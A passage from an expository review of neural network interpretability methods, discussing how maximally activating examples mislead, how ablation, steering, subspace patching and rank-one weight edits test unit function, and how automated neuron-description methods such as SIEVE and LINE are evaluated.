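Photographs of Border Collies rarely include the other breed, so the same photographs are likely to activate both units most. The maximizing image for B leaves out the other breed, and the one for A may too, because including it wouldn't increase A's activation. The units can be distinguished only with an input that contains the other breed. For example, if an image shows both breeds clearly (p = q = 1), A's activation is 2 and B's is 0.

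Hesse and colleagues showed that dataset examples can suggest the wrong concept in a small network that they trained to distinguish images with one green pixel from images with none. All the images also contained 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responded to green. The image patch that activated this output most contained only the other colours, so someone relying on it would have missed the role of green. The patch that activated it least contained the green pixel.

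They then looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation with the patch added.

| Patch pasted into the image | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
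| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches had little effect, so the drop doesn't simply come from spoiling the image. The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. The effect was also clear in ResNet-50's first block but much smaller in its middle blocks.

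These shares are high partly because the definition is easy to satisfy. A neuron qualifies if any concept suppresses it in some context, and the researchers had picked the patches that activated each channel least. Since nearly every channel qualifies, knowing that a channel encodes an absence is less useful than knowing which concepts suppress it and by how much. In three examples from ResNet-50, channels that helped the network recognize one class were suppressed by parts of similar classes. For instance, parts of a Leonberger suppressed a channel important for recognizing Border Collies. The researchers chose three consistent patches out of eight for each example, and the full sets for two of these channels contained several different concepts.

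The suppression also affects how the network classifies images. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the border. The classification changed for 84 per cent of images, against 8 per cent for random patches. The new objects in the patches could have caused many of these changes, so the researchers repeated the test without letting any neuron's activation rise above its original level. The classification then changed for 8.2 per cent of images, against 3.5 per cent for random patches. This smaller difference is better evidence for the effect of suppression.

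Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to existing methods:

- Minimize the activation as well as maximizing it. The search uses the sum before the ReLU, as the Circuits researchers did when they looked at photographs that suppressed 3b:379.
- Calculate attributions for a class on images of other classes. An ordinary attribution map for "Border Collie" uses photographs of Border Collies, which rarely contain what would count against the answer. On a photograph of another breed, the map can show which parts lower the Border Collie score.

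An experiment on skin images shows how correcting a network can fail if researchers ignore what it infers from a missing feature. The researchers trained a network on images in which every benign spot had a colourful patch and no malignant spot did. A standard correction penalized the network for using the patch as evidence that a spot was benign, but the network still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers put patches on malignant spots instead, the network identified only 17 per cent of those spots correctly.

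Also penalizing the patch's influence on the malignant score raised this to 43 per cent. The paper describes the bias as successfully removed, because accuracy on images without patches now matched that of a network trained without the bias. That seems too strong, since the corrected network recognized 88 per cent of malignant spots without a patch, and adding one still halved that rate.

Both changes still require judgment, because adding a concept to a photograph always alters something else in it, and negative attributions can be noise. In networks whose activation function also passes on negative values, a strongly negative activation may itself represent a concept, so the researcher has to work out what the sign means.

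### Using broader samples

Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that researchers should test interpretations on several datasets. This can catch a label that fits only one kind of text, but only if the datasets differ in the right way. Two collections from similar websites may well have the same gaps. When the top examples differ between datasets, the researcher still has to decide whether the neuron has two meanings or one broader meaning.

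Yan and colleagues tried to measure how much a label depends on the dataset. They repeatedly resampled the images, reran the labelling method and collected the resulting labels into a set of candidate concepts. Under the method's assumptions, the set contains the right concept with a chosen probability. Reporting the set conveys uncertainty that is lost when reporting a single label, which might change with the sample. But resampling can't produce an image that the original dataset lacks, and the guarantees assume that the images are a random sample of the inputs that matter. The BERT result is about what happens when that assumption fails.

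A researcher can also control the sample directly. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues that reading a neuron always means measuring a distribution of activations over inputs that someone chose. Two prompts that contain a programming loop may differ in length, variable names and surrounding code, and the neuron's activation will differ too. A few handwritten prompts fix these factors at arbitrary values, while passages from a corpus leave them uncontrolled. The paper instead proposes stating in advance how each factor varies, much as the curve detector researchers varied orientation and radius.

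Sampling from the whole activation range helps reveal second triggers, as it would have for the snow and dog neuron, and also rare ones. In the earlier example with 1,212 images, suppose a researcher divides the range into ten intervals and draws ten images from each. If the rare trigger accounts for the same 1 per cent of images in every interval, the chance of seeing it at least once rises from 9 per cent to about 63 per cent. But the researcher would probably see only one or two odd images among the hundred, and could easily dismiss them as noise.

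Many tools still sample only from a feature's strongest activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one that saves the 1,000 strongest and draws 15 of them at random. It also mentions earlier findings that using more than five to ten top examples adds little to a description. We would expect this if the top examples mostly repeat the main trigger, so examples with weaker activations might still add something.

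However, separate triggers don't necessarily occupy separate parts of the activation range. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that a neuron's categories overlap across activation levels and that its examples become more uniform as activation rises. The middle and lower parts of the range, where a second trigger is most likely to appear, are therefore also the hardest to interpret. Sampling only from zero upward also leaves out every input that suppresses the neuron.

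The same bias can affect how researchers check a finished description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that checking only whether a description fits the top examples measures recall. The description "object" would score very well on this test for almost any image neuron. The study instead measured the correlation between a description and the neuron's activation across all inputs, which penalizes descriptions that are too broad.

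### Descriptions that list several meanings

If a unit has several triggers, as the cat and car unit 4e:55 does, a single label will either leave some out or become too vague. Oikarinen and Weng described each neuron with a weighted list of up to ten concepts instead:

predicted activation = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

A separate model that matches images with text estimates P(c|x), the probability that image x contains concept c. One list of weighted concepts begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The researchers fitted the weights to the whole range of activations. On ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best older method they tested.

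The lists were still far from complete. The researchers replaced a neuron's real activation with the one predicted from the lists and measured how close the network's behavior stayed to normal. On a scale where using the neuron's average activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the lists scored 0.07. One gap, according to Hesse and colleagues, is that the lists describe activations after the ReLU, so they can't distinguish a concept that suppresses the neuron from one that just doesn't activate it.

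For language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* starts with 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations. A program sorts them into five groups by meaning, and a language model writes a description of each group. OpenAI researchers had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but its descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

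To test a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compared the neuron's activations on those texts and on random ones. The table gives average AUC scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

An older method that gives each neuron one description scored 0.64. The best of the five new descriptions did much better, but some of its lead comes from having five attempts. Picking the best of five raised the score from 0.52 to 0.65 even when the descriptions were of other neurons. The average new description was about as good as the single older one. The method seems to find at least one good description for many neurons, but the scores don't show that all five describe real meanings. It also always produces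 five groups, even for a neuron with one meaning, and relies on the similarity of the descriptions to show that there is only one.

The researchers also tried excerpts with weaker activations. With the weakest quarter, the best description scored 0.69 and the average one 0.53, hardly better than descriptions of other neurons. They concluded that descriptions are better at higher activations. But a description scores well on this test only if its texts activate the neuron more than random texts do, so an accurate description of a weak trigger could easily score poorly.

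Another approach is to assign meanings to parts of a neuron's activation range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues for this after finding that GPT-2's most active neurons for one class of text were often also the most active for another. When the top 30 per cent of neurons were compared for the two classes of IMDB film reviews, more than 60 per cent overlapped, about twice what would be expected by chance. The study counts such neurons as polysemantic, but a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would also be active for both classes, and few people would say it had two unrelated meanings.

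More recent methods give finer descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) replaces a broad description about shared or typical attributes with a narrower one about traits that several distinct things clearly have. A narrower description is easier to prove wrong, but it may leave out more of what activates the neuron. *DUNE* (2026) splits each neuron into subunits and describes them separately. It split one neuron in a small Gemma model into 24 subunits, whose patterns included mathematical notation and everyday prose. Before the split, that neuron had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, the highest of the three examples shown. A high score for a whole neuron therefore doesn't rule out several meanings.

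## Ablation, steering and weight edits as tests of function

Ablation, steering and weight edits can all help show what a network does with a unit's output, but each tests something different. Ablation tests whether the unit is necessary. If the network gives the same output without the unit, the unit wasn't necessary for that input. Steering tests whether raising the unit's activation is sufficient to produce the effect. A weight edit tests whether a particular connection carries the effect.

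### Necessity and sufficiency in a small example

Suppose a later unit computes y = max(a, b), where a and b are the activations of two earlier units. Both are 1 on images with curves and 0 on blank images. Setting a to 0 on a curve image leaves y at 1 because b is still 1. Setting a to 3 on a blank image raises y from 0 to 3.

The first result suggests that a does nothing, and the second that it has strong control over y. Normally, a is one of two interchangeable signals that a curve is present, which neither result shows. The value of 3 is also higher than anything a or y reaches on these images. Two more edits would make a's role much clearer. Setting both a and b to 0 on a curve image lowers y from 1 to 0, and setting a to 1 on a blank image raises y to 1, its usual value for a curve.

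Weight edits can reveal opposing effects that both ablation and steering miss. Suppose a unit with activation a = 2 feeds two later units, c = 3a and d = −2a, and the output is c + d. The output is 6 − 4 = 2, and ablating the unit lowers it to 0. Cutting only the connection to c changes the output to −4, while cutting only the connection to d changes it to 6. The unit therefore acts through two strong routes that mostly cancel out, so ablating the whole unit has only a modest effect. Researchers have also set weights on a much larger scale, building a curve circuit by hand to test their account of the whole circuit.

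### What replaces the activation

To ablate a unit, a researcher replaces its activation with another value. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average over a dataset (mean ablation) and its activation on a different input (resample ablation, or activation patching). Huang and colleagues used resample ablation when they replaced a neuron's response to one year with its response to another.

These choices can give different answers. In the example with y = max(a, b), suppose half the images contain curves, so the average of a is 0.5.

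| Value put in place of a | y on curve images (normally 1) | y on blank images (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 |
| Average (0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value from a random image | 1 | 1 half of the time, otherwise 0 |

Zero ablation has no effect on y. Mean ablation and resampling leave y unchanged on curve images but change it on blank ones, where a is normally inactive. A researcher who used mean ablation might conclude that the unit matters only for images without curves. Resampling at least uses values that a actually takes, but it can pair them with values of b that never occur with them, such as a = 1 with b = 0.

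The choice of replacement value also matters in real networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing sets of units in image classifiers and found that replacing activations with their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that many ReLU units output zero on most inputs, so the average adds activity where there is usually none. For a unit whose activation always stays between 9 and 11, we would expect zero to do more damage, because it is far outside that range. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that zero ablation may produce off-distribution activations, and they mainly used averages. A claim that a network doesn't need a unit is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says what replaced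 the activation.

### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether a network depends most on the units that respond selectively to one class. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A score of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one.

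They tested a small network that recognizes handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set units to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with this increase (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase error less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers had none. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than unselective ones.

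Morcos and colleagues concluded from this that highly selective units might even harm a network's performance, and that methods that look for the input that most activates a unit may be misleading. But they had measured selectivity for whole classes, and they acknowledged that the result might not hold for units selective for a feature, such as fur or a curve.

Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the ablations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), but also measured accuracy separately for each class. They had trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognize 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy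 for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because overall accuracy is an average over all classes. A drop of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues found, within a single network, that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy, but the more it hurt the worst-affected class.

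The reconciliation is most convincing for networks with many classes, and Zhou and colleagues tested only networks with 365 or 1,000. With ten classes, as in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, losing one class completely could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, so the damage is much easier to see in the average. Their explanation therefore fits the ImageNet result better than the negative correlation on CIFAR-10.

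Judging a unit by the worst-affected of 365 classes could also exaggerate its importance, since some class will usually do worse by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing random combinations of units instead of single units. The damage from removing single units was more concentrated in particular classes, so chance alone doesn't explain it.

They also tested whether what activates a unit predicts what the network loses without it. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict which class would be hurt most by removing each unit, based on how closely the unit's activation matched various visual concepts. For units from two other copies, it predicted the right class 38.67 per cent of the time, which is impressive with 365 classes to choose from. A label based on activations therefore contains information about a unit's function, although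 it often fails to identify the most affected class.

### Removing and inserting groups of units

When several units carry similar information, researchers can learn more by editing them together. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this in VGG-16, another place classifier. The researchers ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to distinguish ski resorts from other places. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

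Removing just those four units lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent (guessing would give 50 per cent). The table shows the effect of removing the 20 most important units and of keeping only those 20.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
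| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. As a group, the 20 units are therefore necessary for recognizing the class and nearly sufficient, provided that the other layers remain intact. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on separate ones, so the chosen units are unlikely to have looked important only by chance.

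The ski resort result is a good example of agreement between methods. The labels for the four units came from the parts of images that activated them, and the ablations showed that the network uses them for a class where snow and mountains matter. But the researchers chose the top 20 units by their effect, so the group's importance doesn't mean that every unit in it has a clear label.

Bau and colleagues also edited a generative adversarial network, a type of network that learns to produce realistic images from random numbers. A unit in the network's generator acts before the image exists, so it can't be detecting anything in the picture. If it tends to be active when the image contains trees, it may be helping to produce them, or it may only be active at the same time as the units that do.

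Researchers removed the 20 units whose activation best matched the trees in generated pictures of churches. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. Other objects stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. So these units help produce trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained without them.

The researchers then raised the activation of 20 door units at different positions in the image. This often added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited the surroundings, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky. Whether activating the units is enough to produce a door therefore depends on the rest of the picture. A researcher who had steered them only in the sky might have concluded that they were unrelated to doors.

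### When the network makes up for an ablation

Redundancy can make an important unit look unnecessary. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some features in an image classifier are present in several units, which helps the network withstand damage. Units a and b in the earlier example are redundant in this way because both are active before any edit.

A backup can also become active only after the ablation. Suppose a later unit computes b = ReLU(5 − a), and the output is a + b. When a is 5, b is 0 and the output is 5. If a researcher sets a to 0, b rises to 5 and the output doesn't change, even though a supplied the whole output before the ablation. Holding b at its original value of 0 during the ablation would show this, because the output would fall to 0.

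McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation, or self-repair, in language models. When they ablated an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another layer made up for some of the loss. They were surprised to find self-repair even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and so rewards having backups. They also found that late feed-forward layers reduce the score of the most likely next token. If these layers reduce it less when an ablation has already lowered it, this could also hide part of the ablation's effect.

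These findings mean that a small change in the output is weak evidence that the ablated part had no role. They concern whole layers, though, so they don't establish how often the network compensates for the loss of a single neuron. Researchers can hold later layers at their original activations to measure the direct effect, or ablate the suspected backups at the same time.

### Steering when features are redundant

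Another response is to steer instead of ablating. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. They give two reasons why ablating a single sparse autoencoder feature often shows no effect. The autoencoder may split one underlying feature into several, so the others still carry the information. The model can also recover the same information from another token. In a preliminary check, ablating a feature rarely changed the behavior they knew it was tied to.

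They therefore steered each feature in both directions, adding a multiple of its direction d to the model's activations x:

x → x + α·m·d

Here m is the feature's highest activation in their dataset and α is 2 or −2. Adding signal works even if other features carry the same information, just as y moved when a increased in the earlier example. Steering in both directions shows what the feature promotes and what it suppresses. For instance, lowering some features associated with vivid storytelling made the model revert to writing like an assistant.

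Redundancy is a good reason not to rely on ablating single features, but successful steering doesn't show that a feature is part of the normal process. If the model never uses a feature for a behavior, but the feature can influence that behavior when pushed hard enough, ablation will have no effect and steering will have a clear one. A redundant feature would give the same results. Ablating all the suspected features at once would help distinguish these cases. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model off-distribution, and they warn against reading the main features they identified as necessary, sufficient or a complete set.

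Their control experiment shows that steering in random directions often produces a consistent effect. For each feature, they generated 72 responses to 12 prompts and divided the responses into six groups of 12 by type of prompt and direction of steering. A feature passed if a language model judge found a consistent effect in at least 10 of the 12 responses in at least two groups. They then ran the same test on 50 random directions, scaled to similar strengths, in each of three layers. The pass rate was 72 per cent in the early layer, 60 per cent in the middle layer and 40 per cent in the late layer.

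A consistent change after steering is therefore very weak evidence that a feature has a particular function. The kind of change is more informative. Between 69 and 85 per cent of the random directions that passed had effects too varied to classify, compared with 21 to 26 per cent of the real features. Some features brought out the model's assistant persona, but none of the random directions did. With only 50 random directions per layer, the control could have missed rare ones that do, but it makes it much less likely that the assistant effects come simply from disturbing the model.

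### The "say a capital" neuron

Arora and colleagues steered a single neuron in another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used attribution to find the neurons that contributed most to the answer.

For the Dallas question, this gave 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. These results are suggestive, but the researchers chose a steering strength separately for each group, which made it easier to find one that changed the answer.

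Their test of the most important "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it used the same strengths on the whole dataset. They multiplied the neuron's activation v(x) by nine values of α, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25:

new activation = α·v(x)

An α of 0 is zero ablation, 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and 2 doubles it. For every question, the researchers recorded the probability of the capital, the state and the original city. Changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions.

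The neuron's automated description, based on what activates it, was the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Its effect fits that description well. The model still seems to work out the state, but stops there instead of continuing to the capital. This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from the state to the capital on these questions.

Multiplying the activation also keeps the test closer to normal use than adding a fixed amount would, because a neuron that is inactive on some input stays inactive whatever the value of α. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether activating the neuron would make the model name a capital in an unrelated text. The researchers chose the neuron for its high attribution score, so it probably isn't typical.

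Arora and colleagues tested larger groups of neurons with two scores that correspond to sufficiency and necessity. For faithfulness, they kept a group of neurons, ablated all the others and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = (group alone − everything ablated)/(full model − everything ablated)

To measure completeness, the other score, they used the same formula but ablated the group and kept everything else. An ideal group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because none of the model's performance on the task should remain without it. On a test of grammar, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents", groups of about 200 neurons came close to both ideal scores.

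Using both scores helps detect redundancy. In the y = max(a, b) example, with curve images and zero ablation, unit a alone has a faithfulness of 1 because it is enough to keep y at 1. But its completeness is also 1, because y stays at 1 when a is ablated. This high completeness score shows that a group containing only a is missing something, and adding b lowers completeness to 0.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

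An edit can have a clear average effect even though it works in the wrong direction on many inputs. If steering raises the score of the intended answer by 2 on 70 examples and lowers it by 1 on another 30, the average change is +1.1, and the average alone doesn't show that the score fell on those 30.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note on a research forum, describes two real cases. In the first, researchers steered a language model on questions about gun rights. The average result changed smoothly as they steered harder, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant fraction of the questions.

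In the second case, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". One autoencoder feature seemed important on average across all the sentences. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one order, so its function was narrower than the average suggested.

The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its average. This helps, although variance can also be high when the effect always has the same direction but differs in size. Reporting how many examples changed in the expected direction would address the problem more directly. The note also warns against trying many explanations for the variation afterwards, since one is likely to fit by chance. Zhou and colleagues avoided much of this danger because their data was already divided into classes.

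### The dispute over patching directions

Researchers also patch directions, which are weighted combinations of units, when they think a feature is spread across a layer. They copy only the part of the activations that lies along the direction from one input to another. If h and h′ are a layer's activations on the two inputs and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

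Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. h₁ varies with x but has no connection to the output, while h₂ has a connection but is always 0. Patching the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally from an input of 3 into an input of 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 3, with 2 coming from h₂ and 1 from h₃. The network would produce the same output for an input of 3, but the patch did not change h₃. Instead, the variation in h₁ activated the normally dormant pathway through h₂.

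The researchers believed they had found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on the task with the two names. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer so that patching it would make the model act as if the names were in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
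|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |
| A direction in the model's running total of all layers' outputs | 140.7% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the layer doesn't seem to help convey the order of the names. But patching one direction within it had a large effect. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the output. Removing that part shouldn't matter if the rest of the direction normally carries the information. Directions without influence are also very common here, because the layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. The last row shows a patch that the researchers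 consider genuine, a view they supported with further tests of how the model uses the direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues credited the examples with advancing the field, but attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

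The three-unit network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of its directions depend partly on how the network is described, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input. They also offer another description of the GPT-2 result, in which the layer might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names but normally cancel out, so patching one stops them from cancelling. The disagreement is then partly about whether the model uses such a pair. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly. Whichever description is right, the large effect of the patch doesn't show that the layer normally helps the model give its answer.

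This problem mainly affects directions, including those of sparse autoencoder features. Patching one whole neuron can't transfer variation from a disconnected neuron to a dormant one. But steering a single neuron can still activate a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, setting h₂ to 1 raises the output by 2, although h₂ is 0 on every real input. Patching h₂ with its activation on another real input would replace 0 with 0 and change nothing. If a neuron affects the output only at activations it never reaches on real inputs, we learn little about its normal function from that effect.

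A similar caution applies to weight edits. Some researchers change a fact in a language model by adding a simple term to one weight matrix W:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

A rank-one weight edit adds (v·h)u to a layer's output for activations h. If v matches the activations for the Eiffel Tower and u pushes the model towards "Rome", the model may now place the tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. The edit can therefore work by creating a new route to the answer, whether or not those weights stored the original fact. The researchers suggest this explains an earlier finding that such edits succeed even in layers where other tests hadn't located the fact. A successful edit shows that the changed weights can produce the new answer. To test whether the original weights stored the fact, a researcher would have to remove existing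 connections and correctly predict what the model can no longer do.

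## Automated descriptions tested by new inputs and interventions

Large networks have far more units than researchers can study by hand. In 2023, OpenAI researchers therefore had one language model, GPT-4, describe the neurons of another, GPT-2, from the texts that activated each neuron most. Because top examples can mislead, a description written this way is only a hypothesis. Newer methods also test it, usually in a loop:

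1. Collect inputs that strongly activate the unit.
2. Have a language model or vision-language model propose a concept that these inputs share.
3. Generate new inputs that contain the concept, and others that don't.
4. Run the new inputs through the network and record the unit's activation.
5. Keep, reject or revise the concept.

The third step matters most because researchers no longer have to rely on a dataset containing the right counterexample. Few methods follow the whole loop exactly, and methods differ in how they choose the concept and what they do when the concept fails.

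### Rejecting concepts that fail a test

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, from March 2026, presents SIEVE, a method for describing neurons in a network's second-to-last layer. SIEVE first divides each neuron's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. If the ratio is below a threshold, normally 10, it skips the neuron as not worth describing. For each remaining neuron, it selects the 20 images with the highest activations.

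SIEVE then crops each image to the region that activates the neuron most and groups the crops that look alike. CLIP compares each group with a list of ready-made concepts, and the two best matches become hypotheses. A neuron with two triggers can therefore get a separate description for each.

Finally, an image generator draws pictures of each concept, and the researchers calculate the activation rate:

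activation rate = generated images above the threshold / all generated images

The threshold here is the activation that only 1 per cent of the dataset images exceed. For one neuron in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so SIEVE rejected the beard description. But 0.26 is still 26 times the rate for the dataset images. Beards may be a weaker second trigger, or the pictures of beards may have contained some curly hair.

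The table gives average activation rates for ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect, an older method that also uses CLIP to choose concepts from a list, did best of the six methods compared with SIEVE.

| Method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Other five older methods | 45.0–51.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| SIEVE without the verification step | 72.9% |
| SIEVE | 86.3% |

The last figure is high partly because the researchers discarded every concept that scored below the average and then averaged the rest. If four concepts had rates of 20, 60, 90 and 98 per cent, this would raise the average from 67 to 94 without improving any description. Discarding bad descriptions is useful, but 72.9 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with 57.9. Even that comparison favors SIEVE if the older methods also had to describe the neurons SIEVE skips.

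The researchers also checked descriptions in the last layer, the only one where the right answer is known, because each unit there stands for a class. They measured how similar each description was to the class name, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect, using the same list of words, scored 0.787. SIEVE was therefore barely better, although units in this layer may be easy for both methods to describe.

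### Revising a concept after each test

SIEVE can reject a concept but doesn't look for a better one. *LINE*, from April 2026, does this by keeping a scoreboard of concepts for each neuron. The scoreboard starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Each round then has four steps:

- A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
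- An image generator draws five pictures of it, with varying camera angles and lighting.
- The network processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score.
- The new concept and its score go on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model receives the three best concepts and proposes a more general one, which is tested the same way. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

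For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognize places, the highest-scoring starting concepts were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model first proposed "parallel bars", which was already on the scoreboard, and then "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third round, it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and remained the best. The seven later rounds produced mostly variations such as "heavy bar", along with repeats of "dumbbell" and "barbell".

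The researchers acknowledge that the search followed the highest-scoring path and neglected other features. Neither "weightlifting" nor the final summary, "table-based exercise" (0.66), explains why "pool table" had scored higher than "dumbbell". The neuron may respond separately to pool tables, which a single label would hide.

The researchers tested 100 neurons in each of six networks: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained once on ImageNet and once on places, and two vision transformers. They compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, with INVERT, which here chose a single ImageNet class name as the label, and with Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a model to caption cropped images. The AUC here compares the neuron's activations on generated pictures of the label with its activations on random photographs. The correlation is calculated across the whole dataset, between the neuron's activation on each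 photograph and a separate vision-language model's rating of how well the label fits that photograph.

| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with starting concepts only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE had the highest average on both measures, but its search mainly improved the AUC, which rewards the same thing as LINE's own score. The search hardly changed the correlation, which was close to zero for every method, so even the best labels predicted very little about the neurons' activations on ordinary photographs. On the two networks trained on places, Describe-and-Dissect had a higher correlation than LINE.

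These researchers also question whether cropping is a good way to analyze neurons, because they think it leaves the captioning model with fragments that it can describe only in vague terms, such as "various perched creatures". SIEVE relies on crops to remove irrelevant backgrounds. Both concerns are reasonable, since a crop can remove the branch from a photograph of a bird but can also remove surroundings required to activate the neuron.

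### Removing the named object from a photograph

A generated picture can show that a concept is enough to activate a neuron. To test whether the concept is also the reason a particular photograph activates it, *LINE* used an image editor that follows written instructions such as "Remove the volcano from the image". These edits eliminated nearly all the activation of the volcano and steam train neurons, and a third neuron's activation fell when the editor removed or altered a barometer.

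The researchers warn that the edits are not always reliable and that someone has to inspect them. For one neuron, the editor failed to remove the object from some photographs. For another neuron, the edits mostly worked, but the activation rose in one of six photographs. When the activation doesn't fall, the label may be wrong, the object may still be there, or the editor may have added something that excites the neuron.

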